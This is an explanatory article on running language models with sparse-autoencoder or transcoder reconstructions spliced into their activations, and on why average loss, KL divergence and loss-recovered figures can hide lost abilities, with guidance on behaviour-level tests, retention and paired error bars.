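# Which abilities and behaviours survive when a language model runs on dictionary reconstructions

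## What does it mean to run a language model on dictionary reconstructions?

Running a language model on dictionary reconstructions means replacing some of its internal numbers, partway through a computation, with an approximation built from a short list of learned components. The practice comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers build these approximations because the components are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers. The approximation always loses something, and researchers usually find out how much the loss matters by putting the approximation back into the running model.

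### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the small model GPT-2 and 4,096 in the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B). To predict the next token, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

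Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on one token's vector at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

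The vector at any depth is the sum of the original token embedding and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. An activation is the vector a model holds at one layer for one token. It can be the residual stream itself or the output of a single part, such as the MLP.

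### The sparse autoencoder

The individual entries of an activation rarely have a single clear meaning. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space. These directions overlap, but the overlap would cause little interference because only a few concepts are present at a time. If that is right, we should be able to write any activation as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set, called the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns this dictionary, and most later work starts from the design in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023).

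An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a sparse code $f(x)$, a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Each entry is the strength of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, then adds the results and a constant vector to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The function $\sigma$ determines which entries are set to zero. ReLU, the simplest choice, sets negative values to zero; TopK keeps only the K largest values; JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. Many papers use "feature" for what this text calls a "latent". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release of SAEs for Google's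 Gemma 2 models, uses "latent" to distinguish the learned directions from the concepts they may or may not correspond to.

Training has two aims, and the loss function has a term for each:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the latents' strengths, pushes the code towards sparsity, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. Raising $\lambda$ gives sparser codes but worse reconstructions. Ideally the penalty would apply to L0, the number of active latents, but ordinary gradient training cannot act on a count directly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes a side effect of penalising strengths instead, called shrinkage, in which the code that minimises the loss slightly understates every strength. In the paper's toy case, an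 SAE with one latent and $\lambda = 1$ outputs 1/2 where the right answer is 1, although a perfect reconstruction was available. TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage by fixing the number of active latents and dropping the penalty.

Neither term in that loss depends on the model's predictions. The SAE learns to make its reconstruction geometrically close to $x$, but closeness can be a misleading measure of quality. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that in many models a few enormous values put nearly all of the variance along one direction, so an SAE that gets this direction right scores very well even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. To find out whether the model can still use the reconstruction, one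 has to run the model on it.

### One spliced forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the model from tokens to predictions. Splicing replaces the model's activation with the reconstruction partway through that run. For example, the reconstruction could come from the SAE that Delisle and Tan trained for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 16,384 latents and allows 64 of them to be active per token.

1. Run the model on a text up to the output of layer 16, about halfway. Each token now has an activation $x$ of 4,096 numbers.
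2. Encode. The SAE turns $x$ into 16,384 strengths, of which at most 64 are above zero.
3. Decode. The weighted sum of those few directions, plus the constant, gives $\hat{x}$, which again has 4,096 numbers.
4. Substitute. Discard $x$ and put $\hat{x}$ in its place.
5. Continue. The remaining layers run on $\hat{x}$ with their ordinary weights, and the model outputs its next-token probabilities.

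The language model's weights don't change. But when reconstructions replace the residual stream at every token, the later layers receive only the information about the text that the active latents carry. Errors can also affect later tokens, because attention in the later layers uses the reconstructed vectors of earlier tokens. A bad reconstruction of one word can therefore spoil a prediction several words later.

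The part that goes missing has a name, the error term, $e = x - \hat{x}$. By definition

$$x = \hat{x} + e$$

Adding the error term $e$ back before step 5 gives the later layers exactly the original activation, so the model behaves as it did before. This is true by definition for any dictionary, even an SAE that always outputs the zero vector. A test of what the dictionary preserves therefore has to leave the error term out.

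It is worth checking which of the two an experiment did, since both are common. Delisle and Tan did both. In one set of experiments they changed the strengths of a few latents to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are", and applied the change to the original activation, which keeps $e$ in place. In another they applied the same kind of change to $\hat{x}$ alone. Success in the first kind says something about the edited latents. It gives no evidence that the model can make the choice on the reconstruction, because the model never had to. (Explanations of model behaviour often keep the error term too, as a separate and uninterpreted ingredient.)

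### Transcoders

An SAE copies an activation the model has already computed. A transcoder imitates a computation. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output, again as a sparse sum of learned directions. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the same encoder and decoder equations as for an SAE and change the target, so that the first term of the loss becomes

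$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. The difference matters for what splicing tests. With an SAE on the MLP's output, the MLP still runs, and the question is how much of its result gets through the bottleneck. With a transcoder the MLP does not run at all, and the dictionary has to do its work.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Some of these are skip transcoders, which add a linear map from input to output so that the latents only have to account for the rest. For the two smallest models, they also trained cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to later layers as well as their own. Replacing the MLP at every layer with a transcoder produces a replacement model, which is a much harsher test than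 a splice at one layer.

Where the splice happens also matters. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream damaged Gemma 2's predictions more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, even though the share of variance left unexplained was about the same at all three sites. They conjecture that one MLP or attention layer contributes only a small fraction of the residual stream, so even a large error in its output is small relative to the whole stream, while an error in the stream itself affects everything downstream. A good score for an MLP dictionary is therefore partly due to the small contribution of a single MLP.

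### Measuring the damage

The standard measure of a language model's predictions is cross-entropy loss. It is the average of $-\ln p$ over the positions in a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A loss of 2.0 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%.

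The loss gap is the spliced model's loss minus the original's on the same text. Papers also call it delta loss or delta cross-entropy, and Delisle and Tan call it splice cost. Their measurements, which used one SAE in the middle of each model and about 18,000 predictions per model, show roughly how large the gap can be. The last column is calculated from the gap as $e^{-\text{gap}}$.

| Model | Clean loss (nats) | Loss gap (nats) | Typical probability of the correct token, relative to the original |
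|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 92% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 89% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 92% |

These are fairly small dictionaries, trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Lieberum and colleagues trained theirs on four to sixteen billion.

The loss gap depends only on the probability of the token that happened to come next. KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the whole distributions. If the original model gives token $v$ the probability $P(v)$ and the spliced model gives it $Q(v)$, the divergence at one position is

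$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

and one again averages over positions. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens 50%, 40% and 10%, the spliced model gives them 50%, 10% and 40%, and the first one turns out to be correct. The loss gap at that position is zero. The KL divergence is 0.42 nats, because the model's second choice has changed.

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions match. The loss gap, however, can be negative if the reconstruction happens to help prediction, and *ScopeSAE* (2026) documents an SAE for which it was. A negative loss gap counts as an improvement in prediction, but it is still a discrepancy for someone who wants to know what the original model does.

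A gap of 0.1 nats is hard to judge on its own, so many papers rescale it. They run the model a third time with the activation ablated, usually set to all zeros, and report the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does no better than all zeros scores 0%. Current SAEs tend to score near the top of this range. For example, *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports 97–99% for its ordinary dictionaries of about 16,000 latents.

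Suppose the clean loss is 2.0 nats, the spliced loss 3.0 and the ablated loss 13.0. The loss recovered is $1 - 1/11$, or 91%, even though the typical probability of the correct token has dropped from about 14% to 5%. The score is high because the ablated model is so bad. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8 nats, so the ablated model does worse than chance. If the ablated loss had been 5.0, the same spliced loss would have scored 67%.

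Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) made this objection with a real case in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They spliced an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss by the zero-ablation measure. They also calculated that a language model would need only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute to reach the spliced model's loss. The compute figure seems much more informative, but few people outside a large lab could calculate it. For everyone else, the raw loss gap in nats is the safer number to compare, provided the model and the text are the same.

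All of these figures are averages over text, and the damage a dictionary does varies with the kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues computed theirs on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each, from data similar to Gemma's pretraining text. When they repeated the measurement on separate collections, the loss gap was smallest on formulaic mathematics problems and largest on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. In *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) regard the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging a dictionary.

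People usually use a dictionary to study how the model does something specific, such as recall a fact, pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, or refuse a dangerous request. Before trusting a dictionary-based explanation of the behaviour, they would want to know whether the model still shows it when running on the reconstruction. An average over two million tokens of mostly unrelated text does not measure this.

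## How can a small rise in average loss hide the failure of a whole ability?

Suppose five tokens in every thousand depend on some ability, such as recalling a fact. The original model is good at them: its loss there is 0.2 nats, which means it gives the right token a probability of 82%. Now splice in a dictionary that has lost this ability entirely and is otherwise perfect. On those five tokens the loss goes up to 4.6 nats, a probability of 1%. Over the whole text, the average rises by

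$$\frac{5 \times (4.6 - 0.2)}{1000} = 0.022 \text{ nats}$$

If the clean loss is 2.5 nats and the ablated loss is 12, a rise of 0.022 nats gives a loss recovered of $1 - 0.022/9.5$, or 99.8%. The dictionary looks almost perfect because it is almost perfect on 995 tokens out of 1,000.

Average loss weights the damage to an ability by the share of tokens that need it, so losing a rare ability barely raises the average. If only one token in ten thousand needed the ability, losing it would add 0.0004 nats. Splicing also sometimes helps prediction, so a slight improvement on the other 995 tokens could cancel the 0.022-nat increase.

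### How much room present loss gaps leave

In practice, the increases in loss are larger than 0.022 nats. Delisle and Tan's full set of splicing results, from November 2026, shows increases of 0.080 to 0.238 nats across nine models. Dividing an increase by 4.4 nats gives the share of tokens whose probability could have fallen from 82% to 1% if nothing else had changed.

| Model | Loss gap (nats) | Share of tokens that could have failed this badly |
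|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.080 | 1.8% |
| GPT-2 | 0.081 | 1.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.089 | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.089 | 2.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.108 | 2.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.115 | 2.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.159 | 3.6% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.176 | 4.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.238 | 5.4% |

Even the smallest of these gaps is large enough to include the loss of three separate abilities the size of the one above, and the largest could include the loss of ten.

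Less pessimistically, the same 0.08 nats could come from a slight loss of confidence everywhere, with each correct token at 92% of its former probability. In that case, probably no ability would suffer much. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing where the dictionary's errors occur.

There is some reason to expect the errors to fall on rare things, because SAE training minimises squared error averaged over tokens. A direction that matters for five tokens in a thousand contributes little to that average, so an SAE with a limited number of latents can score well without it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with known true directions. When all directions were equally likely to appear, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions (for one design, 3 out of 3,200). The fourth,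 TopK, found nearly all of them. When some directions appeared more often than others, all four designs recovered only the most active ones. This result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is in a real model, since artificial data contains no abilities to lose.

Delisle and Tan's measurements on real models are more mixed. In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 1.9% of tokens have unusually large activations, and the SAE's squared error on those tokens, leaving out the one dominant direction, was 18 times its error on the rest. In GPT-2, the error on such tokens was less than half the error on the others. When Delisle and Tan passed the dominant direction through unchanged instead of having the SAE reconstruct it, Qwen's loss gap fell from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. So the damage can be very uneven, but a substantial part of a loss gap can also come from a quirk of the activations with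 no obvious connection to any ability.

Researchers who study long documents also face dilution, and they have a partial remedy. Most tokens in a long document are predictable from the last few sentences, so average loss barely changes if a model can't use anything further back. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes a measure called LongPPL, in which a reference model scores every token twice, once with the full text before it and once with only a short nearby chunk. LongPPL averages the tested model's loss over only the tokens that clearly gain from the full text, leaving out any that are still hard to predict with it. The choice of tokens seems to matter a great deal. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens passed such a filter. Perplexity (the exponential of average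 loss) on those tokens had a correlation of −0.96 with task performance, compared with about zero for perplexity on the other 91%.

Those figures compare ordinary models on long texts, so they don't apply directly to splicing. We could still use the same method and measure the loss gap only on the tokens that need the ability. If those tokens are rare, the average is noisy. The LongPPL evaluation skips any document with fewer than ten key tokens because its score occasionally jumps to enormous values.

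### The same rise can flip every answer or none

Measuring loss on the relevant tokens removes dilution, but loss still doesn't match the way people usually score abilities. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, so a correct answer scores the same at 51% as at 99%.

Suppose splicing raises the loss on the correct answer by 0.1 nats, which takes about a tenth off its probability. Three questions show what can happen:

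| Question | Correct answer | Strongest wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close call, and the lost probability goes to the rival | 52% → 47% | 46% → 51% | Answer flips |
| Close call, and both options lose probability to unrelated tokens | 52% → 47% | 46% → 42% | No change |
| Confident answer, and the lost probability goes to the rival | 95% → 86% | 3% → 12% | No change |

All three rows have the same loss gap, but accuracy would fall from 100% to 0% on a benchmark made up entirely of questions like the one in the top row. It wouldn't change on a benchmark of questions like those in the other two.

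Direct evidence on this comes mostly from compressed models. Compression rounds a model's weights or deletes some of them to reduce its size or the computation it needs. Like a spliced model, a compressed model is a slightly damaged copy of the original, although the damage is of a different kind. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) reports that the correlation between perplexity and accuracy under compression was 0.77 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage, but 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The paper gives the same explanation as the table, that accuracy depends on how the options rank, while perplexity depends on how much probability they have.

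Accuracy is also an average, so it can hide changes. If ten answers out of a hundred go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) therefore counts "flips", the share of answers that changed in either direction, and reports that KL divergence tracks them well. Flips are arguably a better measure for someone who wants to explain the original model, because they include the answers that splicing corrects.

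*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B, using GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, while Wanda also takes into account how strongly each weight's input fires. At a matched KL divergence of 0.10 nats, the two pruned models changed the top-ranked token at nearly the same rate, but the magnitude-pruned model lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the Wanda-pruned model gained 4.8. Dilution can't explain the difference, because the divergence was measured on GSM8K text in both cases. The difference seems to depend on which tokens changed. The comparison covers only one pair of methods on one model, so it shows that such a split is possible but not how often it happens.

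### What a KL figure guarantees

KL divergence does come with a guarantee. Pinsker's inequality limits how far the probability of any event $A$ can shift between two distributions:

$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

The middle quantity is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. At a position where the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. So a token with a probability of 90% in the original model has a probability of at least 80% in the spliced one.

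For rankings, Felicio proves that the top token can change only where total variation is at least half the gap in probability between the original model's two most likely tokens. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the top token can therefore change only where that gap is 20 percentage points or less. Published KL figures would be quite reassuring if they applied to each position separately.

They are averages, however, and usually averages over web text. Say the average is 0.02 nats and a task takes up 0.5% of the tokens. If all the divergence falls on the task, the divergence there is

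$$\frac{0.02}{0.005} = 4 \text{ nats}$$

and Pinsker's inequality allows a shift of $\sqrt{4/2} \approx 1.41$. No probability can shift by more than 1, so the bound says nothing. It runs out at 2 nats, which means that an average of 0.02 guarantees nothing about any task that fills 1% of the text or less. The failure in the opening example would fit under this average. Going from 82% to 1% takes a divergence of about 3.3 nats at each affected token, if the other tokens share the freed probability in proportion. Over the whole text that comes to 0.0165.

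Measuring KL on the task itself restores the guarantee. If KL averages 0.02 nats over the positions where the model answers, the probability of the right answer shifts by at most 0.1 on average. The bound holds for averages because the square root of an average is never smaller than the average of the square roots. The probability could still shift by more than 0.1 on some questions, and the model's top answer could change where two answers were nearly tied.

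Felicio's main experiment gives an idea of what happens inside these bounds. It measured how often the top-ranked token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. For small perturbations, the share of changed tokens grew roughly as the square root of KL divergence. If a perturbation shifts the model's raw token scores by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the gap between the two leading scores moves in proportion to $\varepsilon$. But KL divergence has its minimum at zero, where nothing has changed, so near that point it can grow only as $\varepsilon^2$. Cutting the KL divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed tokens.

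The constant in front of the square root varied about fourfold across models and texts, from 0.130 to 0.565. At 0.02 nats, that range corresponds to between 1.8% and 8% of top tokens changing. Most of the variation came from how concentrated the divergence was. Felicio measures this by dividing the average of the per-token square roots by the square root of the average divergence, which gives 1 when every token has the same divergence and less when a few tokens account for most of it. The ratio was 0.75 on ordinary text and 0.38 on GSM8K, where most tokens in a worked solution are near-certain and a handful are open to change. If a fraction $s$ of tokens accounted for all the divergence in equal shares, the ratio would be $\sqrt{s}$, so 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of tokens accounting for all of it.

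KL divergence is more reliable for comparing two damaged models when they share the same original model and are tested on the same text. In those comparisons, it gave the smaller divergence to the model that changed more tokens in only 0.2% of cases. Across different models and texts, it made this error in 10.8% of cases, compared with 1.3% for total variation, which Felicio recommends reporting. The share of changed tokens was usually within about 30% of the total variation.

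None of the 802 copies ran on dictionary reconstructions. Felicio expects the pattern to hold for damage that changes the raw scores roughly as random noise would, and to need checking for other kinds of damage. A dictionary's error may not resemble random noise, because it consists of whatever the latents failed to capture, which may be the same thing every time.

### Errors over a long answer

So far each prediction has been a single step on a fixed text. In free generation the model has to continue from its own output, and small differences have many chances to matter. Suppose the spliced and original models agree on the top token 99% of the time. If disagreements were independent, the chance of agreeing on every token of a 500-token answer would be

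$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$$

Pinsker's inequality doesn't help either. KL divergences add up along a sequence, so at 0.02 nats per token the total reaches 2 nats after 100 tokens. At that point the inequality only limits the total variation distance to at most 1, which is always true.

The 0.7% figure may be badly off, partly because it depends on errors being independent. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives the same formula, $(1-r)^{l}$ for an error rate $r$ and an output of $l$ tokens, as the result of "naively" assuming independence. In the paper's own model, errors grow with length because attention repeatedly passes tokens through the same fixed matrices. If so, later tokens are more likely to be wrong than earlier ones, and the formula overestimates the chance that a long output is free of errors.

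Clustering has the opposite effect. Felicio tested an independence assumption on speculative decoding, in which a faster model drafts several tokens and the full model checks them. Predictions that treated disagreements between the two models as independent were off in the same direction for all 43 pairs of models, by a little over two percentage points on average, because disagreements come in clusters. The effect on complete agreement could be much larger. At a disagreement rate of 1%, a 500-token answer has five disagreements on average. If they always came in groups of five, there would be one group per answer on average, and about 37% of answers would have no disagreements.

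Full agreement is also a very strict standard. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If only an exact match counts, a single wrong token makes the answer fail, since no later token can undo it. If near-equivalent outputs are acceptable, errors add up and the answer fails only when their total exceeds some tolerance. Most abilities belong to the second case. For example, a proof can still be valid if it uses "hence" where the original model would have used "so".

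Arbuzov and colleagues propose a formula that separates the tokens that matter from those that don't:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key decisions, such as a factual claim or a logical step, with error rate $e_{\text{key}}$. The rest have a much lower error rate, $e_{\text{non}}$. On this account, after a key error the model continues fluently, and every later token is consistent with the mistake.

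Suppose again that the spliced model disagrees with the original on an average of five tokens in a 500-token answer, and that ten of the 500 are key tokens. Assume that a disagreement ruins the answer at a key token and is harmless anywhere else. If disagreements fall evenly, each key token fails 1% of the time and the whole answer survives with probability $0.99^{10}$, or 90%. If two of the five fall on key tokens on average, each key token fails 20% of the time and the answer survives with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. Top-1 agreement is 99% in both cases. A few mismatches at key tokens can therefore ruin a long answer that would survive many mismatches elsewhere. The two-rate formula is a proposal based on other people's results, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured its three quantities together on one benchmark.

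### Reading the loss gap as lost training

Another problem with loss is its scale. A language model's loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly at the end, so the last few hundredths of a nat take an enormous amount of compute. Gao and colleagues allowed for this in 2024 by converting GPT-4's loss when running on their dictionary's reconstructions into the training compute needed to reach that loss, which was 10% of the original model's.

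In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give a fuller conversion from loss to pretraining compute for a small model with 67 million parameters. Their method splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces, rather than using a dictionary, and runs the model on the few pieces that matter for each token. Like a dictionary reconstruction, this produces an imperfect stand-in with a somewhat higher loss. They then find the point in the original model's training at which it had that same loss, and call the result the pretraining compute recovered. The original model finishes training with a loss of 2.71 nats.

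| Loss of the stand-in (nats) | Rise over the original | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

The rows come from different rules for switching pieces off. A rise of 0.01 nats cancels the improvement from the last 18% of training, and a rise of 0.13 nats cancels the improvement from almost the last three quarters. Delisle and Tan's loss gaps of 0.08 to 0.24 nats lie in the steep part of this range, but we can't use this table to work out how much training those gaps would cancel in their models, because every model has its own training curve.

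Bushnaq and colleagues note that papers rarely report this measure, and they know of only one other figure, Gao's. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Gao and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train a model of similar loss, while Bushnaq and colleagues used a point partway through an existing run. A model stopped partway through training usually has a higher loss than one scheduled to finish at that point, so Bushnaq's method is probably more generous.

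Compute recovered is the same average on a different scale, so dilution affects it just as much. It can also mislead because it compares the spliced model to one with less training. A model that has had a tenth of its training is worse at almost everything difficult, whereas a spliced model with the same loss might be fine at most things and unable to do one of them.

### Could a large model lose most of its workings and still look intact?

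A more radical form of the dilution argument concerns model size. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, such as the rest of a half-finished word, a preposition, or the end of a stock phrase. A small part of a large model may be enough to predict these. Destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-2 would probably change its output considerably, because GPT-2 has little spare capacity. After the same damage to GPT-4, the remaining 5% might still get most of the common tokens roughly right. On this argument, the same loss gap or KL divergence means more destruction in a larger model, so the standard measures will understate the damage more as models grow.

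Nobody has counted the circuits in either model, so this is a thought experiment, but some of the evidence fits it. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need dictionaries with more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, which suggests that larger models contain more to capture. In Delisle and Tan's table, GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B have almost the same loss gap, although Gemma is about 70 times larger. If the argument is right, Gemma's dictionary is missing far more than GPT-2's.

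Interpretability researchers who accept the worry still disagree about what to do. Some object that the compute measure needs a reliable scaling curve for each family of models, which is hard to get. Others argue that a dictionary could greatly reduce the model's effective compute and still be a good tool, so the test should be whether it helps with some practical task. A related reply is that fidelity has to be weighed against how well people can explain the latents, since keeping the raw activation would give a perfect reconstruction but teach us nothing. Some also doubt that switching from loss to KL divergence makes any difference, since common tokens dominate both averages.

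The most practical suggestion is to use the damaged model and see what is wrong with it. Researchers could talk to it, or give it a broad exam such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and look at the drop in each subject separately. This needs no scaling curve, and if a test measures only one ability, good predictions on easy tokens can't raise the average enough to obscure that ability's failure.

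## How is the survival of an ability tested, and what does the test add to loss metrics?

A behaviour-level test runs the original model and the spliced model on the same task and compares their answers. The result depends on several choices.

1. Choose the site, meaning the layer and whether the dictionary replaces the residual stream or the output of one component.
2. Choose the token positions. Splicing only the prompt tests whether the reconstruction carries what the model needs from the question. Splicing only the answer lets later layers look back at intact activations of the question. Splicing every token is the strictest version.
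3. Choose how many latents may be active. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, allowed 64 per token in SAEs for three models, to make them comparable, although the SAE for Llama-3-8B came from training with 192. Some of the damage they measured in Llama probably comes from that choice.
4. Choose the task and the scoring. With ranked options, the researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of answers. With free generation, the model writes its own answer, and it can fail for dull reasons, such as no longer putting the answer where the scoring program looks for it.
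5. Run both models on the same items and keep every answer, not just the totals.

SAEs are often trained without special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). Splicing such an SAE in at every position would apply it to a kind of activation it was not trained on, and a bad reconstruction at a special token could affect the whole text.

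### Retention

Suppose the original model gets 60% of four-option questions right and the spliced model gets 50%. It would be misleading to say that the spliced model keeps 50/60, or 83%, of the ability, because guessing alone would score 25%. Retention subtracts chance from both scores:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{spliced} - \text{chance}}{\text{original} - \text{chance}} = \frac{50 - 25}{60 - 25} = 71\%$$

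The same ten-point drop, from 60% to 50%, would give a retention of 0% on a yes-or-no benchmark, because guessing scores 50% there. On a task with free-form answers, where guessing scores close to zero, it would give 83%.

Retention is only useful when the original model is clearly better than chance. On WinoGrande, a two-option test of what a pronoun refers to, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured 51.0% for GPT-2 and 51.7% for its spliced version. The resulting retention of 170% is meaningless because GPT-2 scored only one point above the 50% expected by chance.

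### Which answers changed

On 1,000 questions, a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% means 100 fewer correct answers. The spliced model might have lost 100 correct answers and gained none, or lost 250 and gained 150. Retention is 71% either way, but of the 600 questions the original model got right, the spliced model still gets 500 right in the first case and only 350 in the second.

The flip count in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* would distinguish these cases (10% against 40%). It leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because users may not care about them. An interpretability researcher might care, since a model's mistakes also need explaining. It therefore seems worth counting those changes separately.

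Keeping the answers paired also gives a better error bar. If the spliced model loses $b$ answers and gains $c$ out of $n$, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing under the root. Here are the standard errors for the example, in percentage points:

| Quantity | 1,000 items | 14,000 items |
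|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one model, near 50% | 1.6 | 0.42 |
| Change in accuracy, ignoring the pairing | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Change, paired, with 25% lost and 15% gained | 2.0 | 0.53 |
| Change, paired, with 10% lost and none gained | 0.95 | 0.25 |

Pairing helps a lot when the spliced model mostly agrees with the original, and very little when it doesn't. Retention is noisier than the change in accuracy because its formula divides by the original's margin over chance. With 1,000 items, the retention of 71% has a standard error of about 3 points in the case with no gains and about 5 points in the other.

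MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which is plenty for an overall score. But each of its 57 subjects has only about 250 questions on average, so one model's accuracy on a subject has a standard error of about 3 points. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of the 57 subjects would show a statistically significant change even if splicing did nothing. Many benchmarks have even fewer questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 points for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when a model solves half of them.

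These formulas assume that questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives versions for clustered questions, such as several about the same passage, for which the plain formulas usually understate the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

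A small benchmark may show no significant drop only because it has too few items to detect one. To support a claim that an ability survived, the researcher should fix a tolerable drop in advance, say 2 points, and then check that the confidence interval excludes anything worse. If 40% of answers switch between right and wrong, half in each direction, accuracy doesn't change. But with 1,000 items the 95% interval for the change runs from −3.9 to +3.9 points, so a drop of more than 2 points remains possible. With 14,000 items the interval narrows to about −1 to +1, which excludes a drop that large.

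### What to compare the spliced model with

Some flips would happen without any dictionary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to measure how much they differ when there is no true effect. The same check makes sense for splicing, particularly with free generation, where random sampling makes answers vary. Always taking the top-ranked token doesn't entirely remove this variation. Felicio found that when models computed their scores in a common 16-bit number format, the two leading tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of positions. That is about six ties in a 500-token answer, and a tiny numerical difference could change which token is chosen at each one.

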